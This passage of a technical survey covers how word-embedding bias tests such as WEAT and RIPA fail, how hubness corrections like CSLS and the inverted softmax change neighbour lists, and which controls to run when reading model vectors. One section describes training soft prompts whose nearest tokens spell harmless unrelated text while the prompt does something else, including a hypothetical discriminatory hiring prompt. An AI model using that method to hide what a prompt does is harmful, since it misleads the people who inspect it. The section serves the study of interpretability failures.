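The p-value is misleading here because two words can be assigned to two lists in only two ways. Neither gives a larger difference than the real one, so the strict count is zero out of two. Counting ties, as May and colleagues do, would make the p-value 0.5. The effect size is also forced here, though not in the 2016 tests, whose target lists all had at least eight words. But the reversal doesn't depend on the length of the target lists. "Door" is closer to "masculine" than "curtain" is, relative to "feminine", and the order changes with "man" and "woman". A longer attribute list averages over such disagreements without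 showing them.

As a replacement, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association, or RIPA. For a single pair of words x and y, it is the dot product of a word's vector with the direction from y to x:

w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖.

RIPA keeps the magnitude that WEAT's effect size discards. "Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations" argued that RIPA is also robust to the choice of word pair, so replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" would make little difference, provided that the pairs have roughly the same offset.

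In practice that condition often seems to fail. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) measured the gender bias of 320 professions with ten different pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "her" and "his", and checked how often the pairs agreed on the direction of the bias. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, treating each pair as a judge. Agreement was 0.42 for RIPA, 0.45 for two measures that use cosine, and 0.29 for a measure that uses a word's nearest neighbours. Even "professor", "professors" and "Professor" could get different scores. RIPA's results therefore still depend on word choice, even though it fixes the problem of magnitude.

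### Where the word lists come from

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected the word lists, or seeds, that earlier studies had used and found little guidance on how to select them. Researchers often reuse lists that others developed for a different setting. In case studies of three English text collections, Antoniak and Mimno describe how the seeds' social biases and linguistic features can affect the measurement.

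In *Sexism in the Judiciary* (2021), a study of 6.7 million US court decisions, Baker Gillis combined the career words from the 2016 WEAT paper with a list of gendered words from another study and found a slight bias against women in employment, with a score of −0.03. Using only some of the words from the list changed the score to +0.013, a bias against men.

To judge whether such scores mean anything, Baker Gillis computed the gender scores of the 20,000 most frequent words. The mean was −0.004 and the standard deviation 0.074, so both results are well within the ordinary range. This check is sensible but strict, because an average over eight words varies less than the score of a single word. If the words were independent, the averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.026, and −0.03 would still be only about one standard deviation from the mean.

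Baker Gillis then built new lists from the words that differed most in frequency between sentences about men and sentences about women. These gave much larger scores, −0.19 for employment and 0.22 for family. The result is partly circular, since words that occur mainly with one gender will lie closer to that gender's words. But it does show that the text contains a strong pattern that the borrowed lists missed.

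The lists can also measure something other than their label. The gendered words in the court study included "mother", "daughter", "aunt" and "nephew", which are also family words, so they would lie closer to "marriage" than to "salary" even in a text that treated men and women alike.

Translating the word lists adds further problems. Lauscher and Glavaš translated WEAT into several languages for *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019). Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues found in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) that nearly all the nouns for science, mathematics and art in the Spanish lists were grammatically feminine. In languages with grammatical gender, words of the same gender tend to have similar vectors, so part of the score would reflect grammar. They replaced many of the nouns with adjectives, which can take both masculine and feminine forms.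 They also replaced names such as "Amy", which is uncommon in Spanish and sounds upper-class.

### Frequency and false confidence

Cosine similarity depends partly on how often a word occurs, and this can look like bias. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain this effect for word2vec and GloVe, where frequent and rare words tend to have vectors of different lengths. Suppose a neutral word's vector has length 3 and a dot product of 3 with the vectors of both a male and a female word. If the male word's vector has length 4 and the female word's has length 5, the cosines are 0.25 and 0.20. The neutral word appears biased toward male by 0.05 only because the male word's vector is shorter.

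WEAT compares two target lists, X and Y, so a shift that affects both equally would cancel, but the shift can differ between them. A second neutral word of length 3, with a dot product of 1.2 with both attribute words, would have cosines of 0.10 and 0.08, making it closer to the male word by only 0.02. If X contained words like the first neutral word and Y contained words like the second, WEAT would show a difference even though each word has equal dot products with the male and female attribute words. Pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally frequent in most texts, which limits the error, but lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may differ in frequency.

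Valentini and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, tested how word frequency affects measured gender bias. In embeddings of Wikipedia, cosine-based measures tended to show a male bias in frequent words and, with GloVe, also a female bias in rare ones. They then shuffled the text, which preserved each word's frequency but removed its context, and trained new embeddings. Measured bias still varied with frequency, although the shuffled text no longer contained any real association between words and gender. They suggest this happens because the male and female context words differ in frequency.

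A measure based on pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance, showed no clear dependence on frequency. It still tended slightly towards male bias.

WEAT's statistics may also make the results look more certain than they are. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object that such measures average the cosines for each target word and treat the averages as single observations. This hides how much the cosines vary within an attribute list. In our example, if each attribute list had 25 words and a target word's cosines with them had a standard deviation of 0.1, the word's association would have a standard error of about 0.03, several times the differences that produced an effect size of 1.7.

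Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak generated data from a null model without the intended bias and found that the usual methods could easily give results similar to the published ones. They propose instead a hierarchical Bayesian model that uses the individual cosines and estimates uncertainty separately for single words and whole lists. They applied it to word lists for religion, gender and race, with neutral lists as a control, and describe a more complicated picture than a single number suggests. Their criticism concerns how confidently one can infer bias and does not imply that the embeddings have none.

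### Bias in the vectors and bias in applications

Many researchers used WEAT to check whether they had removed bias from an embedding, hoping that systems built on it would then treat people more fairly. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether they would, using hundreds of trained models. They made embeddings more or less biased by changing the balance of the training text and by moving the vectors after training. They then used the embeddings to detect hate speech in English or Spanish tweets and to work out which person a pronoun refers to in English.

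For each application, they compared WEAT scores with differences in precision and recall between groups. A system that resolves pronouns is biased, for instance, if it makes more errors when the farmer in a sentence is a woman. The clearest relation was a moderate positive correlation in this task with word2vec, but it disappeared with fastText. One would most expect a correlation in this task, since both the WEAT lists and the test sentences are about careers.

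For English hate speech, WEAT and recall were positively related when the vectors were moved and negatively related when the text was changed. Even without these changes, the direction of the bias depended on the embedding. Precision was 10 percentage points higher for hate speech against men than against women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against using WEAT to measure bias in models but still consider it a good descriptive tool for studying human texts. This distinction seems right, because an embedding can record a real association that a particular application never uses or that the application's later training overrides.

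### Which findings replicate

The case for WEAT as a descriptive tool depends on results that hold when the text, training method or word list changes. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues repeated all their tests with word2vec vectors from Google News and again found large, statistically significant effects. They also found that, across 50 occupations, the association of an occupation's name with female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job in US labour statistics. For names that both men and women have, the correlation with the share of women among people with the name was 0.84. These correlations are better evidence than an effect size because they compare the associations with facts from outside the embedding.

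In *Argument from Old Man's View*, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth (2020) ran seven of the WEAT tests on five embeddings. They trained three of these on texts from online debate sites. The other two were pre-trained: the GloVe embedding from the 2016 study, and Numberbatch, which its developers had tried to debias. A positive score means the association is in the same direction as the stereotype.

| Test | Lowest | Highest | Positive in |
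|---|---|---|---|
| European or African American names, pleasantness (first version) | −0.06 | 1.44 | 4 of 5 |
| the same, with other names | −0.10 | 1.58 | 4 of 5 |
| the same, with other names and attributes | 0.13 | 1.38 | 5 of 5 |
| men's or women's names, career or family | −0.34 | 1.87 | 4 of 5 |
| mathematics or arts, gender | −0.31 | 1.09 | 4 of 5 |
| science or arts, gender | 0.46 | 1.31 | 5 of 5 |
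| young or old people's names, pleasantness | 0.32 | 1.25 | 5 of 5 |

The score is positive in 31 of the 35 cases, so the direction of these associations replicates fairly well, but their size does not. The first three rows are tests of the same association with different words, and their scores on one debate site were −0.06, 0.50 and 0.42. Spliethöver and Wachsmuth warn that using names to stand for social groups has unpredictable effects.

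Some of the variation may come from the training itself. Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021), in *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, trained embeddings repeatedly on the same texts of 40 to 50 million words, changing only the random starting point. For word2vec and GloVe, two runs shared fewer than 60% of a word's nearest neighbours on average, even after 30 passes through the text. For fastText, they shared about 90%. A result from a single embedding may therefore reflect the training run as much as the text.

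The study by Ethayarajh and colleagues criticises WEAT but also supports the claim that embeddings contain gender stereotypes. They used RIPA to compare the gender association of words in a word2vec embedding of Wikipedia with the association expected from the text. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength of the association hardly changed, from 0.125 in the text to 0.119 in the embedding. For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, it rose from 0.253 to 0.450. The comparison relies on estimated constants, so the exact amounts are uncertain, but a general error in scale would have affected the neutral words too.

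On a scale where negative values mean female, "nurse" scored −0.19 in the text and −1.05 in the embedding. "Doctor" scored −0.14 in the text and −0.06 in the embedding, so it leaned slightly female in both. The stereotyped contrast between the two words in this embedding came almost entirely from "nurse".

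## Corrections for hubs and what they cost

Most corrections for hubs estimate each candidate's popularity term and subtract it. If s(q, c) is the score of candidate c for query q, they rank the candidates by

s(q, c) − b(c),

where b(c) is large for candidates that score well with many queries. Estimating b(c) takes a collection of other query vectors, known as reference queries or a query bank. The methods differ mainly in how much weight they give to each reference query.

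### Subtracting an average

Centring gives all the reference queries the same weight. For the dot product, it works like this:

1. Average the reference queries to get m.
2. Subtract m from the query.
3. Score each candidate by (q − m) · c.

Centring changes the score to q · c − m · c, which removes the popularity term exactly. The equivalent for cosine is to subtract each candidate's average cosine with the reference queries. *NeighborRetr*, by Lin, Wang and colleagues, uses this corrected score when training models that match images or videos with text.

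In the earlier example with four words, m was (4, 0), so centring turns the query (4, 1) into (0, 1). "North" now scores 2 and moves from third to first, while "place" and "area" score 0 and "south" scores −2. But "place" and "area" tie for second on all four lists, although they match nothing specific to any query. A candidate with no average advantage can still get onto a list if few others score above their own average.

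Centring also assumes that a single mean describes all the queries. Feldbauer and Flexer (2018), in *A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces*, tested twelve methods on 50 data sets. Centring helped on several text collections but did little on many other data sets. They suggest that real data often form several clusters, each with its own centre. The Euclidean equivalent, which subtracts each point's squared distance to the mean, had worked very well on a single cloud of random points but had hardly any effect on these data sets.

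Standardising also rescales each coordinate by its standard deviation. If queries and candidates have separate means (mᵢ and nᵢ) and standard deviations (σᵢ and ρᵢ), the dot product becomes

Σᵢ (qᵢ − mᵢ)(cᵢ − nᵢ) / (σᵢ ρᵢ).

This keeps an outlier dimension from dominating the score, and Krojer and colleagues used it to remove the hub captions from LatentLens. But it also magnifies coordinates that hardly vary, whether or not the model uses them.

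Nielsen and Hansen use a stronger version that they call f-norm. For each coordinate, they draw one random number per vector from a standard normal distribution. They replace the largest value in that coordinate with the largest random number, the second largest value with the second largest number, and so on, so only a value's rank matters, not how extreme it is. They then scale every vector to length 1. If the coordinates were independent, the vectors would end up spread evenly over a sphere, where strong hubs don't form. F-norm doesn't remove correlations between coordinates, so real vectors only get closer to an even spread.

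### Using only the closest queries

An average over all queries includes many for which the candidate would never come near the top of the list. Cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS, uses only the closest ones. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, designed it for translating words by mapping their vectors into the embedding space of another language and looking up the nearest word there. The formula is

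CSLS(q, c) = 2 cos(q, c) − r(q) − r(c),

where r(c) is the average cosine between the candidate and its K nearest reference queries, and r(q) is the average cosine between the query and its K nearest candidates. They set K to 10 and found that 5 or 50 gave essentially the same results.

Suppose a hub has a cosine of 0.60 with the query and an r(c) of 0.55, while a more specific candidate has a cosine of 0.55 and an r(c) of 0.35. If we leave out r(q), the hub scores 1.20 − 0.55 = 0.65 and the specific candidate scores 1.10 − 0.35 = 0.75. The specific candidate now ranks first despite its lower cosine.

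We can leave out r(q) because it is the same for every candidate, as *Improving Word Translation via Two-Stage Contrastive Learning* (2022) points out. Ranking by CSLS is therefore the same as ranking by cos(q, c) − ½ r(c), so b(c) is half the candidate's average cosine with its closest queries. The r(q) term matters only for comparing scores between queries. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares scores this way to find words that have no good equivalent in another language, which requires knowing how close each word's best match is.

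The inverted softmax comes from Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*. An ordinary softmax divides by a sum over candidates, but this one divides by a sum over queries:

exp(s(q, c)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q′, c)/τ),

where q′ runs over the reference queries and τ is a setting called the temperature. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, show that this gives the same ranking as subtracting

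b(c) = τ log Σ exp(s(q′, c)/τ).

At a very high temperature, b(c) is the candidate's average score plus a constant, so the inverted softmax ranks candidates in the same order as centring. At a very low temperature, b(c) is the candidate's highest score with any reference query.

The sum can run over a fixed bank of other queries instead of the ones the researcher wants to interpret. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) showed that this works even when there is only one new query to look up. The researcher can then compute b(c) once and store it with the candidates.

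Mutual proximity, from Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012), in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, works with distances and asks whether two points are close by each other's standards. For points x and y in a set of n, it is the share of points j that are farther from both of them than they are from each other:

MP(x, y) = |{j : d(x, j) > d(x, y)} ∩ {j : d(y, j) > d(y, x)}| / n.

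A simpler version treats the two conditions as independent and multiplies their probabilities. In a readout, the probabilities would be the share of candidates farther from q than c is, and the share of reference queries farther from c than q is. A hub might be closer to q than 99.9% of candidates are, but if 40% of the reference queries are closer to the hub than q is, its score is about 0.60. A candidate with shares of 99% and 98% scores about 0.97.

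The full version took Feldbauer and Flexer 1,382 seconds on 10,000 points, while an approximation that assumes normally distributed distances took 8 seconds.

### How much the results improve

Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014), in *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem*, found that hubs get worse when the queries are mapped from another space. They looked up the 20 nearest Italian words for each of 1,500 test words. When the queries were the true Italian vectors, no word appeared on more than 11 lists. When the queries were English vectors mapped into the Italian space, at least one word appeared on more than 40. Many interpretability readouts also map their queries first, as the J-lens and the connecting networks of vision-language models do.

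Their main correction reverses the search. It ranks all the reference queries by their similarity to each candidate, then answers a query with the candidate for which that query ranks highest, using cosine to break ties. This raised translation accuracy from 30.3% to 37.7%. Before the correction, the nearest neighbour of "backwardness" was the string "11/09/2002", which was on the nearest-neighbour lists of 110 English words. Afterwards it was "arretratezza", the right answer. But "11/09/2002" was still returned as the translation of "orthodoxies" and "kumaratunga", because some query has to rank first even for a meaningless candidate.

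A second correction divided each candidate's similarities by their overall size. It helped with translation but lowered image-labelling accuracy from 1.0% to 0.8%. Reversing the search raised that accuracy to 1.5%.

Conneau and colleagues compared CSLS with the inverted softmax on 1,500 test words per language pair, with 200,000 candidates. The table gives the percentage of words translated correctly.

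| Translation | No correction | Inverted softmax | CSLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 74.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| English to Russian | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.7 |
| English to Chinese | 40.6 | 35.7 | 42.7 |
| Chinese to English | 30.2 | 37.5 | 36.7 |

CSLS improved every pair they tested, but it doesn't help everywhere. *ADELT* (2023) describes a system that translates code between deep learning libraries. Its developers tried CSLS for matching function names but dropped it, because it made no significant difference to the results from PyTorch to Keras and worsened them from Keras to PyTorch.

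Hubness corrections still improve retrieval with recent models for matching images and text. Pan and colleagues found that the inverted softmax raised the share of captions that retrieved the right image first with CLIP from 58.8% to 66.8%. Their own method, Sinkhorn normalisation, reached 69.3%. It repeatedly rescales the table of scores until all candidates have the same total and all queries have the same total.

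*MINER* (Alquwayfili, AlMeshal and colleagues, 2026) tests how well captions that name one small object retrieve cluttered photographs. With SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind as CLIP, CSLS alone raised first-place accuracy from 47.1% to 50.3% and cut the share of images that no caption retrieved from 1.6% to 0.4%. In a further test on held-out queries, four corrections scored within about a percentage point of one another, but three of them had been tuned. Sinkhorn normalisation varied by up to 8 points across temperatures, and query bank normalisation collapsed at its default setting, which is suited to a different range of cosines. A method like CSLS, which is hardly affected by its one setting, is therefore preferable when there are no right answers to tune on.

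Nielsen and Hansen tested corrections on Sentence-BERT by classifying texts according to their nearest neighbours. For one model, the corrections reduced the average error by 7% to 13% on three collections. For four models that others had trained on more data, combining f-norm with mutual proximity cut the error by 7% to 9% on 20 Newsgroups, a set of forum posts with strong hubs, but hardly changed it on the other two collections, where skewness was only about 2.

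The results for one of these models, all-mpnet-base-v2, on 20 Newsgroups show that hubness and accuracy can change independently.

| Correction | Skewness | Error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11.53 | 29.5% |
| f-norm | 2.32 | 29.3% |
| mutual proximity | 15.80 | 27.2% |
| both | 1.98 | 27.2% |

F-norm removed most of the skewness but barely improved accuracy, while mutual proximity reduced the error but increased the skewness. The collection contains 268 texts that are empty or consist only of spaces. Ten of these were each on more than 100 neighbour lists, and mutual proximity did not change that, although it made most other neighbour relations more symmetric. With both corrections applied, each of the 268 was on between 4 and 17 lists. Nielsen and Hansen count this as an improvement because no text is cut off from the rest any more, but an empty text is useless to someone reading the lists,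 even if such texts are spread evenly across them.

Feldbauer and Flexer also found, across 50 data sets, that reducing hubness did not always improve classification. Methods that count how many neighbours two points share were among the best at reducing hubness but made classification worse. Local scaling, which divides each distance by the typical distances around both points, was the only method that gave significantly better classification than both Euclidean and cosine distance. Across methods, accuracy correlated with how often two points were on each other's nearest-neighbour lists (rank correlation 0.72), but not with how well a method stopped central points from becoming hubs (−0.05).

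### The reference queries are a second pool

A correction makes the list depend on the reference queries as well as the candidates. In the CSLS example, the specific candidate had an average cosine of 0.35 with its closest reference queries. If the bank contained more queries on the same subject, this average would rise, and above 0.45 the hub would rank first again, even though the query, the candidates and the cosines between them had not changed.

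If the reference queries all come from texts about churches, centring removes what they have in common, and "church" may drop off the list of nearest neighbours for a vector that clearly encodes it. "Church" would stay on the list if the reference queries came from general text. Neither list is wrong, but the first shows how the vector differs from others about churches, and the second shows how it differs from text in general.

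In retrieval experiments, a correction can help much less when its bank doesn't match the queries. On a collection of videos, Pan and colleagues ranked the right video first for 43.9% of captions without a correction. Sinkhorn normalisation raised this to 49.2% when the test captions served as the bank, but only to 44.5% with captions from the training data. Banks from other data sets did considerably worse than banks from the same data set. By contrast, Alquwayfili and colleagues still gained 2.65 points with a separate bank, instead of 2.80. A bank can therefore work well without containing the queries under study if it closely resembles them. In a language model, it should at least come from the same layer, since the hubs can change between layers.

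Lin and colleagues object that all corrections of this kind require knowing the data distribution in advance, so they reduce hubness during training instead. Interpretability researchers can't do this, since retraining would change the model they want to understand.

### When the hub is the right answer

Pan and colleagues assume that every candidate should be equally likely to be retrieved. This suits their benchmarks, in which each item typically has a single labelled partner, as Lin and colleagues note. The assumption does not hold for words, because a model that often predicts "the" should have "the" on many of its lists, and the prediction hubs that Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni found do follow word frequency.

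The effect of a correction on predictions is easy to work out. If the scores are logarithms of the model's probabilities and τ is 1, the inverted softmax ranks each token y after a context x by

p(y | x) / Σ p(y | x′),

with x′ running over the reference contexts. This is the token's probability here relative to its usual probability. Suppose that "the" has a probability of 0.3 here and 0.06 on average, while "belfry" has 0.001 here and 0.00001 on average. The ratio is 5 for "the" and 100 for "belfry", so "belfry" ranks first, although the model is 300 times as likely to write "the". As with EmbedFilter, the corrected list no longer shows the model's predictions.

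The ratio also favours rare tokens. If a junk token's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its ratio is 1,000, and it ranks above both words. In a vocabulary with hundreds of undertrained tokens, a correction may replace familiar hubs with strings that the model would almost never produce.

Even in retrieval, some hubs are relevant to many queries. Lin and colleagues call these good hubs and warn that some methods penalise them along with the bad ones. With CLIP, the relevant images tended to have lower k-occurrences than the worst hubs, so a very high count is some evidence against a candidate. But they judged relevance by whether an image's original caption resembled the query, and this test can't be applied to an unfamiliar vector inside a model because it has no caption.

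A correction can also make an uninformative vector look meaningful. If a vector equals the mean of the queries plus a little noise, its neighbours without a correction are the hubs, and a reader who has seen the same words on other lists may suspect that the vector contains nothing specific. Centring leaves only the noise, and cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of what remains. The new list therefore reflects only noise, even though it will differ from all the others and may look more specific.

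A corrected list of neighbours may look cleaner, but it is not necessarily more faithful to the model. The gains in translation, image search and classification are convincing because those tasks have right answers. In interpretability, the only test is often a judge's opinion of whether the words seem to fit, and removing "the" or a whitespace token will please the judge even if the words that replace it are accidental. When standardising raised the acceptance rates of LatentLens, the judge could at least compare the words with a picture, which is usually not possible for a vector from the middle of a language model.

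### Choosing a correction

The best choice depends on what the list is meant to show.

| Readout | Suggested correction |
|---|---|
| Logit lens at the final layer, to see the model's prediction | none |
| Logit lens or J-lens at an earlier layer, to see what sets a vector apart | subtract each token's average score over vectors from the same layer |
| Embedding lookup or LatentLens on image patches | standardise queries and candidates separately, then use CSLS if hubs remain |
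| Neighbours of a token within one embedding table | leave out unused and very short rows, then use CSLS or mutual proximity |
| A single steering vector or feature | none, unless there are many comparable vectors |

For the logit lens and the J-lens, subtracting a fixed amount per token is better than standardising the coordinates. Standardising would change how much each coordinate contributes to a logit, so the scores would no longer come from the model's own output calculation. Subtracting a fixed amount leaves the difference between two vectors' scores for the same token exactly as it was, and adding the amounts back recovers the original scores. It also removes the effect of any bias in the final normalisation.

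Standardising loses less with embedding lookup and LatentLens, because they use cosine, which isn't the model's own calculation. But it needs enough query vectors to estimate the spread of each coordinate. An estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 5% with 200 independent vectors, and by more than 20% with ten.

Hubness corrections need more than a single vector. If a vector is its own only reference query, centring turns it into zero, and the reversed search of Dinu and colleagues becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour search. Token vectors from ordinary text may be poor reference queries for a steering vector, because a difference between two averages can point in a very different direction from the vectors that were averaged.

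It is also best to leave the list uncorrected if hubness is low. Nielsen and Hansen suggest correcting when the skewness is above 3, and suspect that correcting below this does more harm than good. But their threshold comes from comparing texts with one another and doesn't apply to a vocabulary, where even random lists can exceed it.

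## Controls to run and numbers to report with a neighbour list

A neighbour list can mislead even when it contains no hubs and every word is a close match. Soft prompts demonstrate this most clearly. A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors placed before a model's input and trained until the model does a task well, while the model itself stays unchanged. The vectors need not equal any token's vector, so people often try to read a soft prompt by looking up the token nearest to each vector.

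### Prompts that spell something else

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, set out to make this lookup fail. They chose 62 texts that had nothing to do with the tasks they were training for: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection. For each text t of L tokens, they trained a soft prompt p for GPT-2 Large to minimise

task loss(p) + γ ‖p − E(t)‖² / L,

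where E(t) stands for the token vectors of the text and γ was 0.01. The first term rewards accuracy on the task, and the second keeps the prompt close to the unrelated text. For comparison, they trained prompts of the same length without the second term. They measured how well the nearest tokens reproduced the text by word overlap, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match.

| Task | Accuracy, free prompt | Accuracy, prompt near unrelated text | Word overlap with that text |
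|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9 |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1 |

An overlap of 94 usually means that one word differs. One prompt that sorted film reviews into five classes had nearest tokens that exactly spelled a C++ function for keeping a number within a range. Only very short prompts had low overlap, below 60 for texts of four tokens. The loss of accuracy shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Prompts that stayed close to a correct description of the task also lost about 1.5% of their accuracy on average.

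Khashabi and colleagues explain that each token is the nearest one for a whole region of the space, and that the model can respond differently to different points in that region. Naming the nearest of 50,257 tokens gives less than 16 bits of information, while each vector in GPT-2 Large has 1,280 coordinates. Two vectors can therefore share a nearest token and still have very different effects on the model.

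This proves that such prompts exist, but not that they are common. Training started from the unrelated text and penalised the prompt for moving away from it, whereas nothing holds an ordinary vector near a misleading token. A few words did change. The new word was "terrible" in two of the published film-review examples and "Category" in a news example, so the nearest tokens may have revealed a little about the task where the penalty allowed it. But someone could use the method to mislead on purpose. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants and shows its customers a harmless text as the translation, while the prompt discriminates against a minority.

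With ordinary soft prompts, the lookup tends to be useless rather than deceptive. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) describes the nearest tokens as gibberish and reports that replacing the vectors with those tokens removes the entire performance gain. Some researchers have therefore stopped using the lookup. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) insert the prompt's internal vectors into a second run of the model that asks for a description of the task. The descriptions became more faithful as the prompts got better at their tasks. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) reports that the resulting text is often still unclear, and instead trains a separate model to translate soft prompts into text.

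### Readable tokens in latent reasoning

Latent reasoning models raise a similar problem. Their intermediate steps are vectors fed back into the model as input, so there is no text to check. *LatentRAG* (2026) describes a system that searches for documents this way, and lists the top five logit-lens tokens for each latent vector. The early tokens relate to the first search, and the later ones to the second search and the answer. The paper concludes that the vectors carry information about successive stages of the reasoning.

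Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, compared two latent reasoning models, Coconut and CODI, with controls. Earlier researchers had applied the logit lens to CODI's latent vectors on arithmetic problems, found the intermediate results of the calculation, and concluded that CODI used the vectors as a scratchpad. Aswal and colleagues trained a control model that has the same kind of extra positions but fills them with learned tokens instead of feeding vectors back. The control's vectors matched the correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI's did. In every model, the order of the vectors also matched the order of the steps much less well at later steps.

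The tokens may well accurately reflect what the vectors contain, since the control model could be computing intermediate results too. But they don't support the claim that CODI's special mechanism put those results there. An untouched GPT-2 scored close to zero, so comparing with it alone would have seemed to confirm the claim.

### Control queries

Random query vectors are the cheapest control, and they detect lists that come from the pool and the score alone. They should have the same mean and spread as the real queries. If m is the mean of the real queries, eᵢ their i-th principal direction and λᵢ the variance along it, a suitable random query is

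x = m + Σᵢ √λᵢ zᵢ eᵢ,

with each zᵢ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Directions drawn evenly from the whole space are too easy to beat. In a model with a large shared offset, their cosines with the candidates are near zero, while even an empty vector from the model has high ones.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) shows how a control with random directions changes the interpretation of a result. The study extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Gemma 2 27B and searched 25 million tokens of ordinary text for the places where each vector was most active. The best matches were numerals, punctuation, function words or whitespace 51.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% for 200 random directions. Much of this tendency therefore comes from selecting extreme scores in this collection of texts, and the emotion vectors do better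 than random directions.

Shuffled queries are real vectors paired with the wrong inputs. One computes the neighbour lists as usual, then judges each list against a different picture or passage. This detects lists that seem to fit almost any input. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of the real lists and 40% of the mismatched ones. If we treat 40% as the rate at which any list passes by luck, then (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or half, of all lists pass for a reason other than luck. One can make the test harder by mismatching inputs on the same subject, as Weng and colleagues did with captions.

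Vectors from an untrained copy of the model, with random weights, show how much of the neighbour list comes from the architecture and the input. Because the residual stream starts as the current token's vector, a readout over the input table can return the current word, especially in early layers, even if the model has learned nothing.

A similar check is to compute the same vectors before the first layer. When Hollowell did this, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine of 0.960, compared with 0.987 at layer 31, so most of their closeness came from the words in the stories used to extract them. By contrast, the correlation between the vectors' second main axis and human ratings of arousal (how agitated or calm an emotion is) rose from 0.18 before the first layer to 0.67 at layer 31, so most of it seems to come from the network's processing.

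If a model writes the description, the matching control is to repeat the process without the vector. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trains one to three soft tokens that help a vision-language model find objects in images, then asks the model to describe those objects and condenses the answers into a written instruction. It then repeats every step without the soft tokens. Because the model can also see the images, only the difference in performance between the two instructions can be attributed to the soft tokens.

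### A second pool, and a list without hubs

Looking up the same queries in a second pool shows whether a neighbour list depends on the pool. The two pools should be the same size, because the best score expected by chance rises with the number of candidates. Comparing two random halves of one collection shows how much the labels change through sampling alone, and comparing with a pool from another source shows how much the source matters. The disagreement between J-lenses fitted on English and Chinese texts was informative because lenses fitted on two sets of texts in the same language rarely disagreed.

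Two pools may share few words, so counting identical labels would exaggerate the difference. It is better to ask someone whether the two lists have the same subject, without telling them which pool each list came from. If one pool gives "clocks" and "belfry", the interpretation holds if the other gives "steeple" and "bell", but not if it gives "wristwatch" and "jewellery".

Removing the top hubs tests whether the theme of a neighbour list depends on them. The analyst counts k-occurrences over many queries, deletes the candidates with the highest counts, and looks up the query again. For comparison, the analyst repeats the lookup with the same number of random candidates deleted instead. If the theme disappears only when the hubs are deleted, it was probably a theme of the candidate pool. The report should still include the original list, because this control only diagnoses the problem.

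Related queries can share accidental matches too, so similar neighbour lists for similar vectors are not independent pieces of evidence. In Hollowell's study, eight of the ten vectors for joyful emotions had the same best match in the 25 million tokens. It was the digit in a placeholder like "NAME_1", which had replaced a person's name in a chat log.

### Resampling

A list may also depend on accidents of training. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, trained word embeddings on six collections, including court opinions, newspaper articles and Reddit posts, with four methods. For each combination they trained 50 models in each of three settings:

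- The documents stayed the same and in the same order, so only the randomness of the method varied.
- The documents stayed the same but their order changed.
- Each model got a bootstrap sample, which draws documents at random with replacement, so some appear twice or more and others not at all.

Changing the order added little variation, but bootstrap sampling added a lot for most methods. In opinions from one US appeals court, the ten nearest words to "pregnancy" included "viability" and "abortion" in one sample, and "incarceration" and "visit" in another. No word appears in all seven of the printed lists. A historian with only one of these models could have confidently described how judges think about pregnancy, but another sample of the same opinions would have supported a different description.

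Other words had steadier neighbours. "Selection" was the nearest word to "evolution" in all seven printed samples from a science forum, though the order below it changed. Neighbours varied more when collections were small or documents were long. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging the cosines over many bootstrap samples, and in a talk on the paper they said about 20 are needed.

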